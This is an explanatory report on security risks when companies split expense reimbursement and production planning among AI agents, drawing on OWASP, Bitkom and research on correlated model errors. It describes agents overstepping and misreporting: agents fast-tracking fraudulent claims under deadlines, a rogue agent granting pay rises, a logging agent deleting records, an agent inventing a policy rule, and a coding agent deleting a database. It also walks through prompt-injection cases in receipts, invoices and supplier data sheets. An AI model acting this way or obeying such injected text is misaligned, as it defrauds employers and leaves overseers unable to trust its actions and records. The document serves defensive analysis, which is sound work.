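# Security risks of multi-agent AI systems in business workflows such as expense reimbursement and production optimisation

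## How business workflows are split among AI agents

An AI agent is software in which a language model, a program that generates text, repeatedly plans a step, acts through tools and observes the result. A multi-agent system is two or more agents that exchange messages, data or tasks. Companies use single agents to process documents, answer customers and write code, and some have started to divide one piece of work among several agents. For example, one agent reads an expense claim and another pays it. Any of these agents can make a mistake or accept a forged document, even when it works alone. Dividing the work removes some risks but adds further security risks, because each agent has to act on what the others pass to it.

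### Agents and the links between them

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government's industry department, distinguishes AI agents from other software by their loop of planning, acting and observing. By this criterion, software that sends a single question to a language model and uses the answer is not an agent.

An agent that reads expense receipts might receive a photograph of a hotel bill and plan to extract the date, merchant and total. It calls a text-recognition tool, but the result has no total because the photograph cuts off the corner. On the next pass through the loop, the agent therefore takes a different step, perhaps asking the employee for a better picture. The "harness", Reid and colleagues' term for the ordinary program code around the model, turns the model's output into actions and feeds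 the outcomes back to the model. It may also hold certain actions until a person approves them.

Two agents form a multi-agent system if one can affect the other's actions or information. They can interact through structured requests between programs, messages in plain English, or a file that both read and write. Two running copies of the same agent count as two agents, since each has its own task and context.

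*Security of AI Agents*, a guide from the German digital industry association Bitkom, describes the usual ways to arrange AI agents. In a network, any agent can call any other and chooses which to call next. This is flexible but soon becomes hard to follow as agents are added, because four agents form six possible pairs and ten form forty-five. In a supervisor arrangement, one agent assigns tasks to the others and combines their results. This makes coordination easier, but the whole system depends on the supervisor. A hierarchical arrangement has several levels of supervisors and suits larger systems.

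The arrangement of agents affects security because it determines which agents can contact each other. In a network, an agent under an attacker's influence can directly contact the agent that pays out money. Under a supervisor, it must first get its request past the supervisor, but an attacker who controls the supervisor can direct all the other agents.

Work moves between agents through handoffs, in which one agent transfers a task to another along with its data and context. The designer must decide which agent takes over, what information to send with the task and how to preserve its context. If the intake agent passes on only a summary of a receipt, every later agent depends on that summary. If it passes on the receipt itself, later agents can check the details, but they also receive anything hidden in the document. In the tightly limited customer-facing systems that companies described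 to Reid and colleagues, agents usually pass on the full original context, which leaves little room for misunderstanding.

Agents can also influence each other without any handoff, through shared memory, which is stored information that several agents read and write. *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, distinguishes short-term memory, which lasts for a session, from long-term memory, which persists. An entry that one agent writes to long-term shared memory on Monday can change what another agent does on Friday, with no message between the two appearing in a log.

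### An expense system and a production system

In OWASP's worked example of expense reimbursement, one agent extracts the details of a claim, processes the attachments and routes the result into the finance workflow. A company could, for example, divide that job among four agents. An intake agent would read the receipts, a policy agent would check the claim against the company's rules, an approval agent would approve or reject it, and a payment agent would pay approved claims.

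The last column of the table lists the sources each agent trusts. Here, an agent trusts a source if it acts on what the source supplies without checking it against anything else.

| Agent | Reads | May change | Trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Receipts, claim forms and the claimant's notes | The claim record: merchant, date, amount, category | The claimant's documents |
| Policy | The claim record and the expense rules | A pass or fail mark on the record, with a reason | The intake agent, for the figures |
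| Approval | The claim record, the policy result and the employee's earlier claims | The claim's status: approved, refused or sent to a person | The intake agent for the figures, the policy agent for the check |
| Payment | Approved claims and staff bank details | Money in the company's account; the "paid" mark on the claim | The approval agent |

Only the intake agent reads the receipt. The other three agents work from the claim record, which serves as their shared memory. By the time a claim reaches the payment agent, it consists only of an amount, a name and a status. The payment agent therefore has less information than the others about why it should make a payment, even though its permission to do so is the most dangerous in the system.

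The production system works through an ERP system (enterprise resource planning software, which holds a company's orders, stock, accounts and payments). The system's outline comes from Bitkom's *Multi-Agenten-Systeme im Kontext von ERP*, a guide for companies that buy or make such software. A planning agent analyses current demand and calculates production quantities. It coordinates with purchasing and logistics agents to obtain materials, calculate delivery times and spot bottlenecks early. A sales agent uses the same data to quote realistic delivery dates. The guide also lists a forecasting agent, called the demand agent below. The permissions are again an illustration, because the guide does not specify them.

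| Agent | Reads | May change | Trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Past orders, open orders and customers' own forecasts | The demand forecast | Customers, and the sales agent's order entries |
| Planning | The forecast, stock levels and machine capacity | The production schedule | The demand agent, and the stock figures in the ERP system |
| Purchasing | The schedule, supplier prices and delivery times | Purchase orders | The planning agent, and suppliers' quotations |
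| Logistics | The schedule, purchase orders and carriers' timetables | Transport bookings and expected arrival dates | The planning and purchasing agents, and carriers |
| Sales | The schedule, stock and arrival dates | Delivery promises and new customer orders | The planning and logistics agents |

The expense system runs in sequence from start to finish, while the production system runs in a loop, because the sales agent's new orders become part of the demand agent's next input. The production system also has many more outside inputs, since customers, suppliers and carriers all supply data that some agent acts on.

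In this version, every agent writes to its own part of the ERP system. Bitkom lists a separate type of agent for making changes in other systems such as the ERP, and advises strictly separating steering the workflow, making decisions, and executing transactions. Fewer agents can then alter the company's books, but the drawback is that one agent carries out the requests of all the others.

### Four terms from security and accounting

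Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. It is indirect when it arrives in a document, web page or tool result. For example, an employee might submit a receipt with small print telling the reader to record the claim as already checked. The injection works if the intake agent does so. Bitkom considers such text impossible to detect reliably, citing a result in mathematical logic about what algorithms can decide. This argument is rather loose, since a filter can be useful without being perfect, but the practical difficulty doesn't depend on it. The model receives both the company's instructions and the claimant's receipt as language, and nothing in that language guarantees that the model will keep the two apart.

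A confused deputy is a component that a less privileged party induces to misuse its legitimate authority. Suppose the payment agent can change bank details in the accounts system but employees cannot. If an employee's note on a claim leads the agent to replace a colleague's account number, the agent is the confused deputy. This requires no stolen password, because the accounts system receives a valid request from an authorised user.

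Least privilege means giving each agent only the permissions its task needs. The intake agent needs to read receipts and fill in the claim record, so it gets no access to bank details. OWASP recommends least privilege as a defence against confused deputies, together with a check on whether the person behind a request had the right to make it.

Segregation of duties is the long-standing accounting rule that no single party may request, approve and pay the same transaction. For example, a manager who submits a restaurant bill may not also approve it and release the money. Reid and colleagues count this rule among the practices that companies can extend from people to agents without reinventing them. However, the rule works among people partly because two colleagues seldom make the same error on the same bill, but two agents that run on the same model may well do so, a problem known as correlated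 failure.

### Comparing the system with a single agent

Much of what can go wrong in these systems could also go wrong if a single agent did the whole job with the same tools and inputs. Any risk that would disappear in that single-agent version comes from the interaction between agents. OWASP describes a multi-agent architecture as a single-agent one plus communication between agents and, optionally, a coordinating agent. The comparison removes those additions.

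Forged receipts are a risk whether one agent or several process a claim. If an employee edits a taxi receipt from £18 to £81 and submits it, a single agent doing the whole job would read £81, just as an intake agent does. This is document fraud, which companies also faced when clerks read the receipts.

Now take an approval that the payment agent trusts because another agent sent it. Someone who can imitate the approval agent, or alter its message on the way, gets paid without persuading anyone that the claim is sound. In the one-agent version no such message exists, and the exposure disappears. (The single agent can still approve a bad claim. That is an error of judgement, which the four-agent system can make as well.)

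For permissions, however, splitting the work can be safer than using one agent. A single agent that handles the whole workflow both reads text from strangers and can move money, so an instruction injected through a receipt can lead directly to a payment. In the four-agent system, the same instruction reaches an intake agent that cannot pay anyone, and it must still get past the policy and approval agents. Companies can therefore split work among agents as a security measure. The benefit depends on the agents having separate permissions. OWASP warns that agents often use machine accounts and keys with overly broad rights. If all four agents share one such account, each agent has all of that account's permissions.

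The forged receipt is harder to classify. It would fool a single agent too, so the comparison counts it as a single-agent problem, but the handoffs between four agents make it look more credible. It enters as a doubtful photograph and reaches the payment agent as a number in a database, with a policy check and an approval attached. Reid and colleagues allow for such cases when they argue that governing a multi-agent system takes more than governing each agent separately. Some failures are new, some belong to the system and cannot be attributed to any one agent, and some are single-agent failures that spread or grow as agents interact.

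Similarly, only part of the risk from shared memory is specific to multi-agent systems. A single agent with long-term memory can also act on a false entry from last week. In a multi-agent system, the entry may come from a different agent, with different inputs and a different standard of checking, and the agent reading it has no way to tell.

### How far companies have adopted such systems

Official statistics mostly count AI use in general, and the UK and US figures below do not count agents separately. Britain's Office for National Statistics found that about 35% of UK businesses with ten or more employees used at least one AI technology in June 2026, up from about 12% in September 2023. About 18% used large language models, the technology behind the agents described above. Only 10% of the businesses that used AI reported using it extensively. In the United States, *The Microstructure of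 AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts the share of firms that used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026 at 18%, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight.

Surveys that do ask about agents are less reliable. Technopolis Group and IFF Research surveyed 3,500 businesses for the UK government between February and May 2025 and found that agentic AI was the least used type among firms that had adopted any AI, but the field has changed quickly since then. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, reported that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue described their organisation as scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year before. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The survey was run by McKinsey, a consultancy with an interest in the subject, and relies on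 respondents' descriptions of their own employers. The rise among large companies is probably real, but the percentages themselves are less certain. The survey also doesn't show how many organisations have agents that communicate with each other, since an organisation that is "scaling agents" may have thousands that never exchange messages.

The best evidence on how deployed agents work internally comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. They surveyed 306 people who build agents, kept the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use, and interviewed 20 teams. In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes. About 93% of the systems serve human users, and the rest serve other software. The interviewed teams often deploy to their own employees first, where errors do less harm and someone is around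 to notice them.

In that survey, 59% of the systems combine several models, but this is not the share of multi-agent systems, because a single agent can also use several models, for instance by sending easy steps to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. Pan and colleagues caution against treating their results as fixed prevalence estimates, since they cover only April to November 2025 in a field that changes quickly. They also note that the respondents probably skew towards the researchers' own professional networks.

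The most direct evidence on multi-agent systems is qualitative. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that, as of mid-2026, companies had many agents but rarely designed them to coordinate. Coding tools were an exception, with one agent starting several workers on parts of a task. Agents belonging to different employees could also form a multi-agent system by accident, by interacting through a shared document or calendar.

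The consultations revealed customer-facing systems built in stages, where one agent routes a query to a specialist and often only one agent is active at a time. The expense system is fairly similar. The production system is further from current practice. Reid and colleagues had not yet seen a company deliberately connect different agents across several business functions through explicit protocols, though they expect efficiency gains from doing so once agents are more common across departments.

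## Expense reimbursement and the threats to a chain of agents

A threat model is a structured list of the ways an attacker could harm a system. The December 2025 version of OWASP's guide includes one for expense reimbursement, with nine threats and a short example of each. The model starts from a single agent, but its examples also include a logging agent, a human resources agent and messages between agents, so it fits the four-agent expense system reasonably well.

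All nine examples are hypothetical. Elsewhere, the guide describes real incidents from software development. An attacker planted a destructive instruction in Amazon's Q coding assistant, and a coding agent from Replit deleted a real database. The expense model cites no incidents. It explains how an attack on an expense system could work, but not how often one would succeed.

### One false claim from receipt to payment

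Suppose an employee forges a £1,900 hotel bill for a trip that never took place. OWASP presents its threats separately, but most of them fit a particular stage in the handling of such a claim. Some begin weeks before the employee submits it, and others matter only after it has been paid.

The preparation could be memory poisoning, which means planting false information in an agent's memory. In OWASP's example, an attacker keeps submitting slightly altered fraudulent transactions. The agent flags them at first, but it adapts and eventually treats them as normal. In the four-agent system, the likely target is the approval agent, which reads the employee's earlier claims. A run of inflated hotel bills would make £1,900 look ordinary. This works only if the agent treats past claims as precedents, including those nobody confirmed. If it compares each claim with a fixed limit, earlier claims can't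 influence its decision.

Goal manipulation becomes possible when the intake agent reads the employee's submitted bill, because hidden text in the document can change the agent's goal. OWASP's example is an agent that comes to prioritise speed over security and approves high-value transactions without verifying them. In the four-agent system, the intake agent can't approve anything, so the hidden text would have to influence approval through the claim record.

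Tool misuse can start with the same document. OWASP describes a malformed invoice that is still valid enough to process and leads the agent to export customer records and email them to the attacker. The company loses data instead of money, so the £1,900 is irrelevant here. The attack requires an agent with an email tool and access to customer records, neither of which it needs to read receipts.

At the policy check, an attacker might attempt what OWASP calls privilege compromise, using a crafted request to exploit a weak role check and move the agent from a restricted role to an administrator's. The attacker could more easily exploit the company's own deadlines, because an agent with a target for processing times may put speed ahead of security checks and fast-track fraudulent claims. OWASP lists this under misaligned and deceptive behaviour. It resembles goal manipulation, except that the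 company set the goal that conflicts with careful checking.

A claim for £1,900 may well exceed the amount that the agents can approve alone, and would then go to a person. In OWASP's scenario for this step, injected instructions make the system escalate thousands of low-priority approvals, and tired reviewers approve the few important ones with little scrutiny.

An attacker could also forge or alter the approval agent's message to the payment agent. OWASP calls this agent communication poisoning. Its own example concerns a later stage, reconciliation, when payments are matched against the accounts. An attacker exploits a badly configured channel to make the system generate fake reconciliation reports, which hide unauthorised withdrawals. A rogue agent, or a malicious or compromised agent inside the system, could bypass the claims process altogether. In OWASP's example, a compromised human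 resources agent uses its access to payroll to grant fraudulent pay rises.

The last step is to remove the evidence. OWASP describes an injected instruction that makes a logging agent delete the fraudulent transactions from the logs. The £1,900 would still appear on the company's bank statement, so an accountant who compared the statement with the log would find a payment missing from the log. The deletion therefore hides much more if the attacker can also fake the reconciliation report.

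### The threats that need several agents

The table applies the comparison with a single agent, or one-agent test, to each threat.

| Threat | In the one-agent version | What several agents change |
|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | Remains | One agent's false entries can mislead another |
| Goal manipulation through documents | Remains, and can lead straight to payment | The hidden text must get past more agents |
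| Tool misuse | Remains | Separate permissions can put a tool out of reach |
| Privilege compromise | Remains | The company has more roles to configure correctly |
| Misaligned behaviour under deadlines | Remains | A later agent may catch a skipped check |
| Log removal | Remains if the agent can edit its log | A logging agent can delete records of other agents' actions |
| Flooded reviewers | Remains | More agents can send requests to the same people |
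| Poisoned agent messages | Disappears | Every handoff offers a message to forge or alter |
| Rogue agents | Remains in part | Other agents may trust the compromised one |

Seven of the nine threats remain in full. OWASP's classification gives a similar result, as it lists only three threats under multi-agent systems: poisoned communication, rogue agents, and human attacks on the delegation and trust between agents. The expense model leaves out the human attacks, although they are relevant to this workflow. In one of OWASP's general examples, an attacker passes a request back and forth between agents that depend on each other, until the system grants it on the assumption that one of them has already checked it.

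The rogue agent threat only sometimes depends on having several agents. In the pay-rise example, any single agent with access to payroll could grant the same increases once an attacker controlled it. Another example in the OWASP guide does depend on interaction between agents. A rogue agent routes a fraudulent transaction through several agents with few privileges, and their partial approvals together bypass a manual check. In an expense system, this might mean splitting the £1,900 into four claims of £475, each just below a £500 limit and sent to a different copy of the approval agent. A single agent that handled all four claims would at least have a chance to add them up.

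The threat of log removal in OWASP's example comes from allowing a language model to edit the log at all. The example includes a logging agent, which makes the threat look specific to multi-agent systems, but a single agent with the same permission could also delete its own traces. A log that accepts only new entries would prevent the deletion in both cases.

### An invented rule in a single agent

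OWASP has published a second expense case. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), from April of that year, applies the organisation's list of threats to systems of several agents. Despite the guide's title, its expense case seems to involve only one agent. MAESTRO's *Case Studies*, a published summary named after the threat-modelling method that the guide uses, lists the expense system as a single agent with document retrieval, tools and human review. Elevate's *Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling*, a consultancy's account of the same guide, also refers to one expense agent. (Readers who compare OWASP's two documents should go by the names of the threats. The label T16, for example, means abuse of the protocols between agents in the December guide and inconsistent model output in the summaries of the April one.)

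The summary considers one chain of events the most dangerous in the case. It begins with an error by the model and needs no attacker. The agent uses retrieval, which means that it searches a store of text for passages close in meaning to its question and adds them to the model's input. MAESTRO's *Cross-Layer Threat Scenarios* works through the chain with illustrative figures:

1. The real policy requires receipts for all expenses over $25. While reasoning about a claim, the model generates a false rule, complete with a section number, under which claims below $1,000 need no receipt.
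2. The agent saves its working notes, and the notes feed into the store that it searches. Nothing marks the rule as the model's own output.
3. An employee submits a $950 claim without a receipt. The agent searches for the receipt requirements, and the false rule comes back because it closely matches the question.
4. The agent concludes that the claim complies and uses its approval tool, which triggers payment.

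The second step is crucial because a search can't return the invented rule if the store holds only documents that staff have approved and the agent can't add to it. The shorter account in *Case Studies* doesn't require the rule to be in the store, since the search finds content that only appears to support it. An ambiguous sentence in the genuine policy might be enough, so restricting the store in this way would reduce the risk but not remove it.

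In the scenario, a person also checks a sample of decisions. If this reviewer checks a random 5% of approvals, the chance that 20 wrongful approvals all go unchecked is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. Even when one is checked, the reviewer sees a reason that cites a numbered section of the policy, and has to look up that section to discover that it doesn't exist.

By the one-agent test, this is a single-agent failure, but dividing the work could make it harder to notice. In the four-agent system, the policy agent would enter a pass and the invented reason in the claim record. The approval agent reads that result but not the expense rules, so it cannot find the error. OWASP's December guide describes the same effect in general terms, with one agent mistaking a suspicious transaction for a legitimate one and later agents validating the mistake and acting on it.

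The April case includes simpler ways to get a bad claim through. MAESTRO notes that a language model may approve a receipt one time and flag the identical receipt the next. If a false claim has a 10% chance of approval each time, and the results are independent, an employee who submits it seven times has a 52% chance of at least one approval, unless something recognises the duplicates. Retrieving past claims can also let a bad one through. Elevate gives the example of an extravagant meal whose description resembles those of earlier meals that the agent wrongly approved, so the search returns bad precedents.

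### Two checking agents that miss the same claims

An obvious response to such errors is to add a second checking agent, which helps more if the two agents miss different claims.

Suppose each checker misses a proportion p of false claims. If the misses are independent, both agents miss a given false claim with probability p². If they are correlated, the probability is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between the two agents' misses. To see why, score each agent 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The probability that both miss is the average of the product of their scores, which equals the product of the averages, p², plus the covariance. Each score has a variance of p(1 − p), so the covariance is ρp(1 − p).

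If each agent misses 5% of false claims and employees submit 200 of them, one checker lets 10 through on average. A second checker with independent misses (ρ = 0) cuts this to 0.5. At ρ = 0.5 the average is 5.25, and at ρ = 1 it is 10 again, because both agents miss exactly the same claims. Two checkers are therefore never worse than one with the same miss rate. The danger is that a company assumes that only 0.5 will get through and drops another safeguard, such as human review.

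Recent measurements found a correlation well above zero. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models judge whether statements from five standard datasets were true, and counted how often two models accepted the same false statement. The correlation was about 0.25 for the models' text answers. When simple classifiers read the models' internal activations instead, average correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.42, depending on the classifier and on whether the two models belonged to the same family. At correlations between 0.25 and 0.42, the checkers in the expense example would let through 2.9 to 4.5 false claims, roughly six to nine times as many as independent checkers would.

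Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a larger panel of nine models from seven families. In the main test, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli calculates the number of effective votes as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of judges and ρ is their average correlation, which gives about 2.2 for the nine judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

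Neither experiment used expense claims. Many of Kohli's items are ambiguous enough for people to disagree about them, which could inflate the shared errors. However, the panel still had only 2.7 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed. By the same measure, panels of people had 4.0 to 5.8. The estimate for people is rough because it treats the annotators as interchangeable, but it suggests that segregation of duties is less effective when language models replace colleagues.

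Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from one family, but accepted about as many of the same false statements. They attribute only about half of the joint errors to correlation, and the rest to each model's own error rate. Correlation matters more when the checkers are more accurate. With a 5% miss rate, chance overlap lets through only 0.5 of the 200 claims, so nearly all the joint misses come from correlation. Lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, the improvement that Gorbett and colleagues measured with one type of classifier, would cut the expected number of joint misses from 3.9 to 3.0. This is worthwhile if the less correlated model is just as accurate.

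The maker's name is a poor guide to which models make different mistakes. Kohli's most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. A company would learn more by testing its candidate pair on old claims with known outcomes. More accurate models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more strongly correlated. A newer pair might miss fewer false claims, but a larger share of those misses could be common to both models.

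Low confidence is also an unreliable sign of error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared models from different providers on 46 hard questions and found that they tended to be highly confident when they chose the same wrong answer. The sample is too small to support strong conclusions, but if the pattern holds, a rule that sends only low-confidence claims to a person would tend to miss such errors.

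These experiments also gave both models the original statement, whereas the policy and approval agents never see the original receipt. If the intake agent misreads £18 as £81, both agents will miss the error, whichever models they run on. For such errors ρ is close to 1, and giving the approval agent the receipt would help more than changing its model.

The formula also assumes that false claims are unrelated to what the agents tend to miss. An employee who discovers that the system never questions parking fees will claim more of them, raising both the miss rate and the losses above the levels measured on ordinary claims.

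### When reviewers have too many claims

When agents are unsure about a claim, they usually pass it to a person. Suppose a reviewer needs four minutes to open the receipt, compare it with the claim record and look up the relevant rule. The reviewer can check 120 claims in an eight-hour day without breaks. If 600 arrive, the reviewer can either spend 48 seconds on each or check 120 properly and leave 480 for the next day, when another 600 may arrive.

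MAESTRO describes how rushed reviewers tend to start approving by reflex and accepting whatever the system suggests. In 48 seconds, a person might read the claim record but probably won't study the receipt. The reviewer then depends on the intake agent's figures and the policy agent's reason, just as the approval agent does, and will tend to miss the same bad claims. A rushed reviewer is therefore a weaker safeguard than the correlation between two models would suggest, because the reviewer no longer checks separate evidence.

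A company can also overload its reviewers without any attacker. If it handles 6,000 claims a day and its agents escalate 2% of them, the reviewer gets 120, the most one person can check. If a cautious update raises the rate to 10%, the reviewer gets 600. A single agent could cause this too, but several agents can overload the reviewer even when each one's escalation rate looks normal. For example, if the intake, policy and approval agents each escalate a different 2% of claims, the reviewer gets 360. Someone therefore has to monitor the total.

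OWASP recommends ranking requests by risk and automating the low-risk ones. This makes the ranking a target, because a fraudster then gains more from one claim that looks routine than from many that look doubtful.

### Testing the threats in simulated finance systems

Security researchers have begun to build attackable versions of such scenarios. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a set of agent safety tests, includes a case in which an agent checks invoices for fraud against lists of suppliers and purchase orders. One sign of fraud is a bank account number that doesn't match the supplier's. The test adds a file that looks like guidance from the accounts department and explains certain mismatches as leftovers from a change of bank details. The user's request stays the same, and the agent fails if it lets the planted guidance override the fraud rules. The test involves only one agent, but the same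 weakness would matter in any system where several agents consult shared reference notes.

OWASP's FinBot simulates a larger finance operation. It is a capture-the-flag game, in which participants score points by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system. OWASP's *Agentic AI Capture The Flag (CTF)* (2025), a demonstration in August 2025, focused on goal manipulation. By April 2026, when OWASP published *FinBot CTF Is Live* (2026), the platform had several agents that register suppliers, detect fraud, process invoices and send messages.

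FinBot deals with suppliers' invoices instead of employees' expenses, but the two workflows are very similar. *OWASP FinBot Lab* (Oakley and Modalavalasa, 2026) describes a sequence of intake, validation, approval, transfer of funds and reconciliation. A supervisor agent, called the orchestrator, routes tasks and context to five others, which handle supplier onboarding, invoices, fraud and compliance, payments, and communication. In one example, an agent approves a $50,000 invoice because the invoice's description claims that the finance chief has already approved it. A single agent could make that mistake, but the interaction between agents matters more in another problem that OWASP highlights, where malicious data from one supplier can spread through shared context into the agents that administrators use and into other suppliers' accounts.

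Praxen's *FinBot Analysis Report* (May 2026), an automated analysis, describes a simpler version of FinBot in which one agent validates invoices, checks them for fraud and approves, rejects or escalates them. The agent's declared rules require a fraud check before every approval and a human decision on any invoice with a sign of fraud. Praxen still reports 14 findings for this agent, seven of them critical. OWASP built FinBot to be vulnerable, so the count is not an estimate of how many weaknesses a commercial invoice system would have.

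## Production planning and the effects of false data between agents

False data in an expense system usually leads to a payment, which an accountant can later find on a bank statement. In production planning, it changes what a company buys, makes and promises to its customers. Suppose someone inflates the demand figure by a fifth in the production system based on Bitkom's ERP example. The purchasing agent then orders too much steel, and the logistics agent books too many lorries. The sales agent may quote later delivery dates to real customers because the schedule looks full.

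Bitkom's design includes a shared knowledge layer, which holds master data, process models and company rules for all the agents. This helps stop agents from working with different versions of the same figure. However, a single false entry reaches every agent, so their agreement does not show that the entry is correct.

### Research systems for planning and machine control

In *Multi-agentic production planning utilising simulation and optimisation*, Korth, Benfer and Lanza (2026) describe a planning system they built, in which four agents work in a fixed order. A strategy agent interprets the planner's request, an analysis agent examines the production system, a data agent prepares the input tables, and a simulation agent tests the plan in a simulated factory. An optimisation program, rather than the language models, calculates how many units of each product to make before changing over to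 the next, and in what order to make the products.

The researchers tested the system on data from an automotive supplier with eleven assembly lines and more than 1,000 orders a week. They ran seven experiments 20 times each, changing shift lengths, demand, processing times or available operating time, alone or in combination. When only one of these changed, the agents always handled it correctly on the first attempt. When all four changed at once, the agents prepared the scenario correctly in 90% of runs and updated the simulation correctly in 80%. One round of human feedback corrected the remaining runs.

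None of the experiments used falsified data, but the design suggests what would happen. The optimiser puts meeting customer demand ahead of changeover and storage costs. If the figures in the demand table were 20% too high, it would try to schedule the extra units, and the simulation would show whether the lines could make them. The optimiser and simulation reduce the risk that a language model invents a plan that can't work, but they contain no information about whether customers really want the goods.

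*Designing Multi-LLM-Agent Systems for Material Flow Simulation in Production Systems* (Korth, Benfer and Lanza, 2026) describes a four-agent system that completed more tasks than a single agent on 30 test questions, although the single agent was 32% faster. Each handoff carries only part of the context, because passing on everything raised the cost and risked confusing the next agent with irrelevant messages. Companies therefore have a practical reason to trim handoffs, but an agent that never receives the customer's order can't check whether the demand figure matches it.

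In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026) connected agents to simulated machines. The simulated factory is modelled on a small demonstration lab, where six stations around a conveyor belt assemble wooden blocks on plates. The agents move plates, insert blocks and inspect the results by calling the machines' functions. The researchers compared a supervisor arrangement, a network of peers and a single agent on nine tasks, with ten runs of each. This comparison is close to an experimental version of the one-agent test.

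### False demand and sensor figures

A false stock or machine reading can stop production. If the ERP system shows 5,000 screws when the shelf is empty, the purchasing agent orders none and the line soon runs out. The false figure is likely to pass the planning agent's check because it is plausible and in the right field, and the agent has no other information about the warehouse.

Three of Köhle and colleagues' tasks involved hidden faults of this general kind. The table shows how often each arrangement completed the order.

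| Hidden fault | Supervisor | Peers | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All blocks at one station are defective | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| A station reports inserting blocks but inserts none | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| The conveyor reports moving a plate that has not moved | 100% | 50% | 40% |

These were equipment faults, but an attacker who altered a machine's report could create the same situation. No arrangement was best on every task. Seeing the whole conveyor helped the supervisor find another route for the plate, but with the defective blocks it usually sent the work back and forth between assembly and inspection until time ran out, without trying the other assembly station. With only ten runs per task, small differences mean little, but the gap between 20% and 100% is probably real.

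The agents could recognise these faults by comparing the machine's report with the quality inspection or a running summary of the factory's state. When the researchers removed the summary from the single agent's input, its success rate on the conveyor fault fell from 40% to 20%. An attacker who could alter the summary as well as the machine's report would make the fault much harder to detect.

A false demand figure mainly causes waste. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, gives a hypothetical example in which nobody intends harm. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" in a bar chart as "105K". The other agents do their jobs correctly, given the number they receive. The purchasing agent places rush orders for materials, the planning agent reorganises the factory and books overtime,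 and the logistics agent reserves trucks and warehouses. By the time managers notice, the company has committed millions.

Someone could cause a milder version on purpose. A customer who fears a shortage might exaggerate its forecast to reserve capacity, since a forecast doesn't oblige it to buy anything. A competitor with access to the order data might inflate the figures just to waste the company's money.

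### Amplification when an order returns as demand

The agents can also enlarge a figure themselves. Suppose real demand is 1,000 units per planning cycle. The planning agent adds a 10% safety margin, for a total of 1,100. The purchasing agent has no information about this margin and adds another 10%, so it orders materials for 1,210 units.

If the system works properly, the error stops there, at 21%. Now suppose that the sales agent finds the order for 1,210 in the ERP system and reads it as new customer demand. The next cycle starts from 1,210 and ends with an order for 1,464. The third ends with 1,772. After n cycles the order is

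1,000 × 1.21ⁿ

and no attacker has been involved.

If an attacker inflates the first demand figure by 20%, the three orders are 1,452, 1,757 and 2,126. Although the attacker acted only once, the false 200 units grow to 354 extra units by the third order. An attacker who could add 20% in every cycle would raise the third order to 3,061.

Local checks could easily miss the false increase and the margins added to it. If each agent rejects any figure more than 15% above the one it received, both 10% margins pass, and so does the sales agent's entry, which copies the order exactly. A check at the start might accept the false 20% increase if demand often varies that much from month to month. To catch the error, the company would have to compare the order with what customers requested, which none of these checks does.

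The growth depends on how much of the order returns as demand. Suppose the sales agent misreads a share f of the surplus (the order minus the real demand of 1,000 units) as new demand. Each cycle then multiplies the effect of a false figure by 1.21f. If f is 1, the 200 false units add 242, 293 and 354 units to the three orders. If f is 0.5, they add 242, 146 and 89, so the effect dies away. The effect grows only if f is above 1/1.21, or about 83%. A company can therefore stop the runaway growth without eliminating every misreading, though with f = 0.5 the orders would still settle at about 1,532, well above real demand.

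Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, observed a related kind of amplification in the Beer Game, a training exercise in which a retailer orders from a wholesaler, the wholesaler from a distributor, and the distributor from a factory. Human players tend to turn small changes in customer demand into large swings at the factory, which is known as the bullwhip effect. The researchers gave each role to an AI agent and ran the game 30 times with the same customer demand.

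The agents' orders still differed from run to run. The differences were small at the retailer and larger further up the supply chain, and they grew over time. With the model Qwen-3 4B, the most expensive run cost 80% more than the average, and with GPT-5 mini it cost more than twice the average. Taking the most common answer from 10 or even 100 attempts at each order didn't solve the problem. Long and colleagues attribute this to systematic errors that recur across attempts, such as overreacting to a backlog or overlooking goods already on the way.

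This instability makes falsification harder to detect. If orders vary widely when nothing has changed, a planner who sees one that is 20% too high has little reason to suspect an attack. Stronger models may be steadier, however, since the choice of model mattered most and the agents' costs in the best setup were up to 80% lower than those of student teams.

Sharing the current customer demand with every agent also cut GPT-5 mini's costs by about 18%. This would help against the feedback in the worked example because each agent would see a number that the others hadn't inflated, but it wouldn't protect against an attacker who falsified the shared number.

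### Messages from suppliers

A hidden instruction in a supplier's message can mislead the purchasing agent. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) examines this risk for industrial documents, which companies increasingly give to language models to generate other documents. An injected instruction could falsify the new document or make the model leak information. For example, a supplier's data sheet might cause an agent to write the wrong pressure rating into the company's purchase specification. The next agent would receive the error in an internal document, with no trace of the supplier's text.

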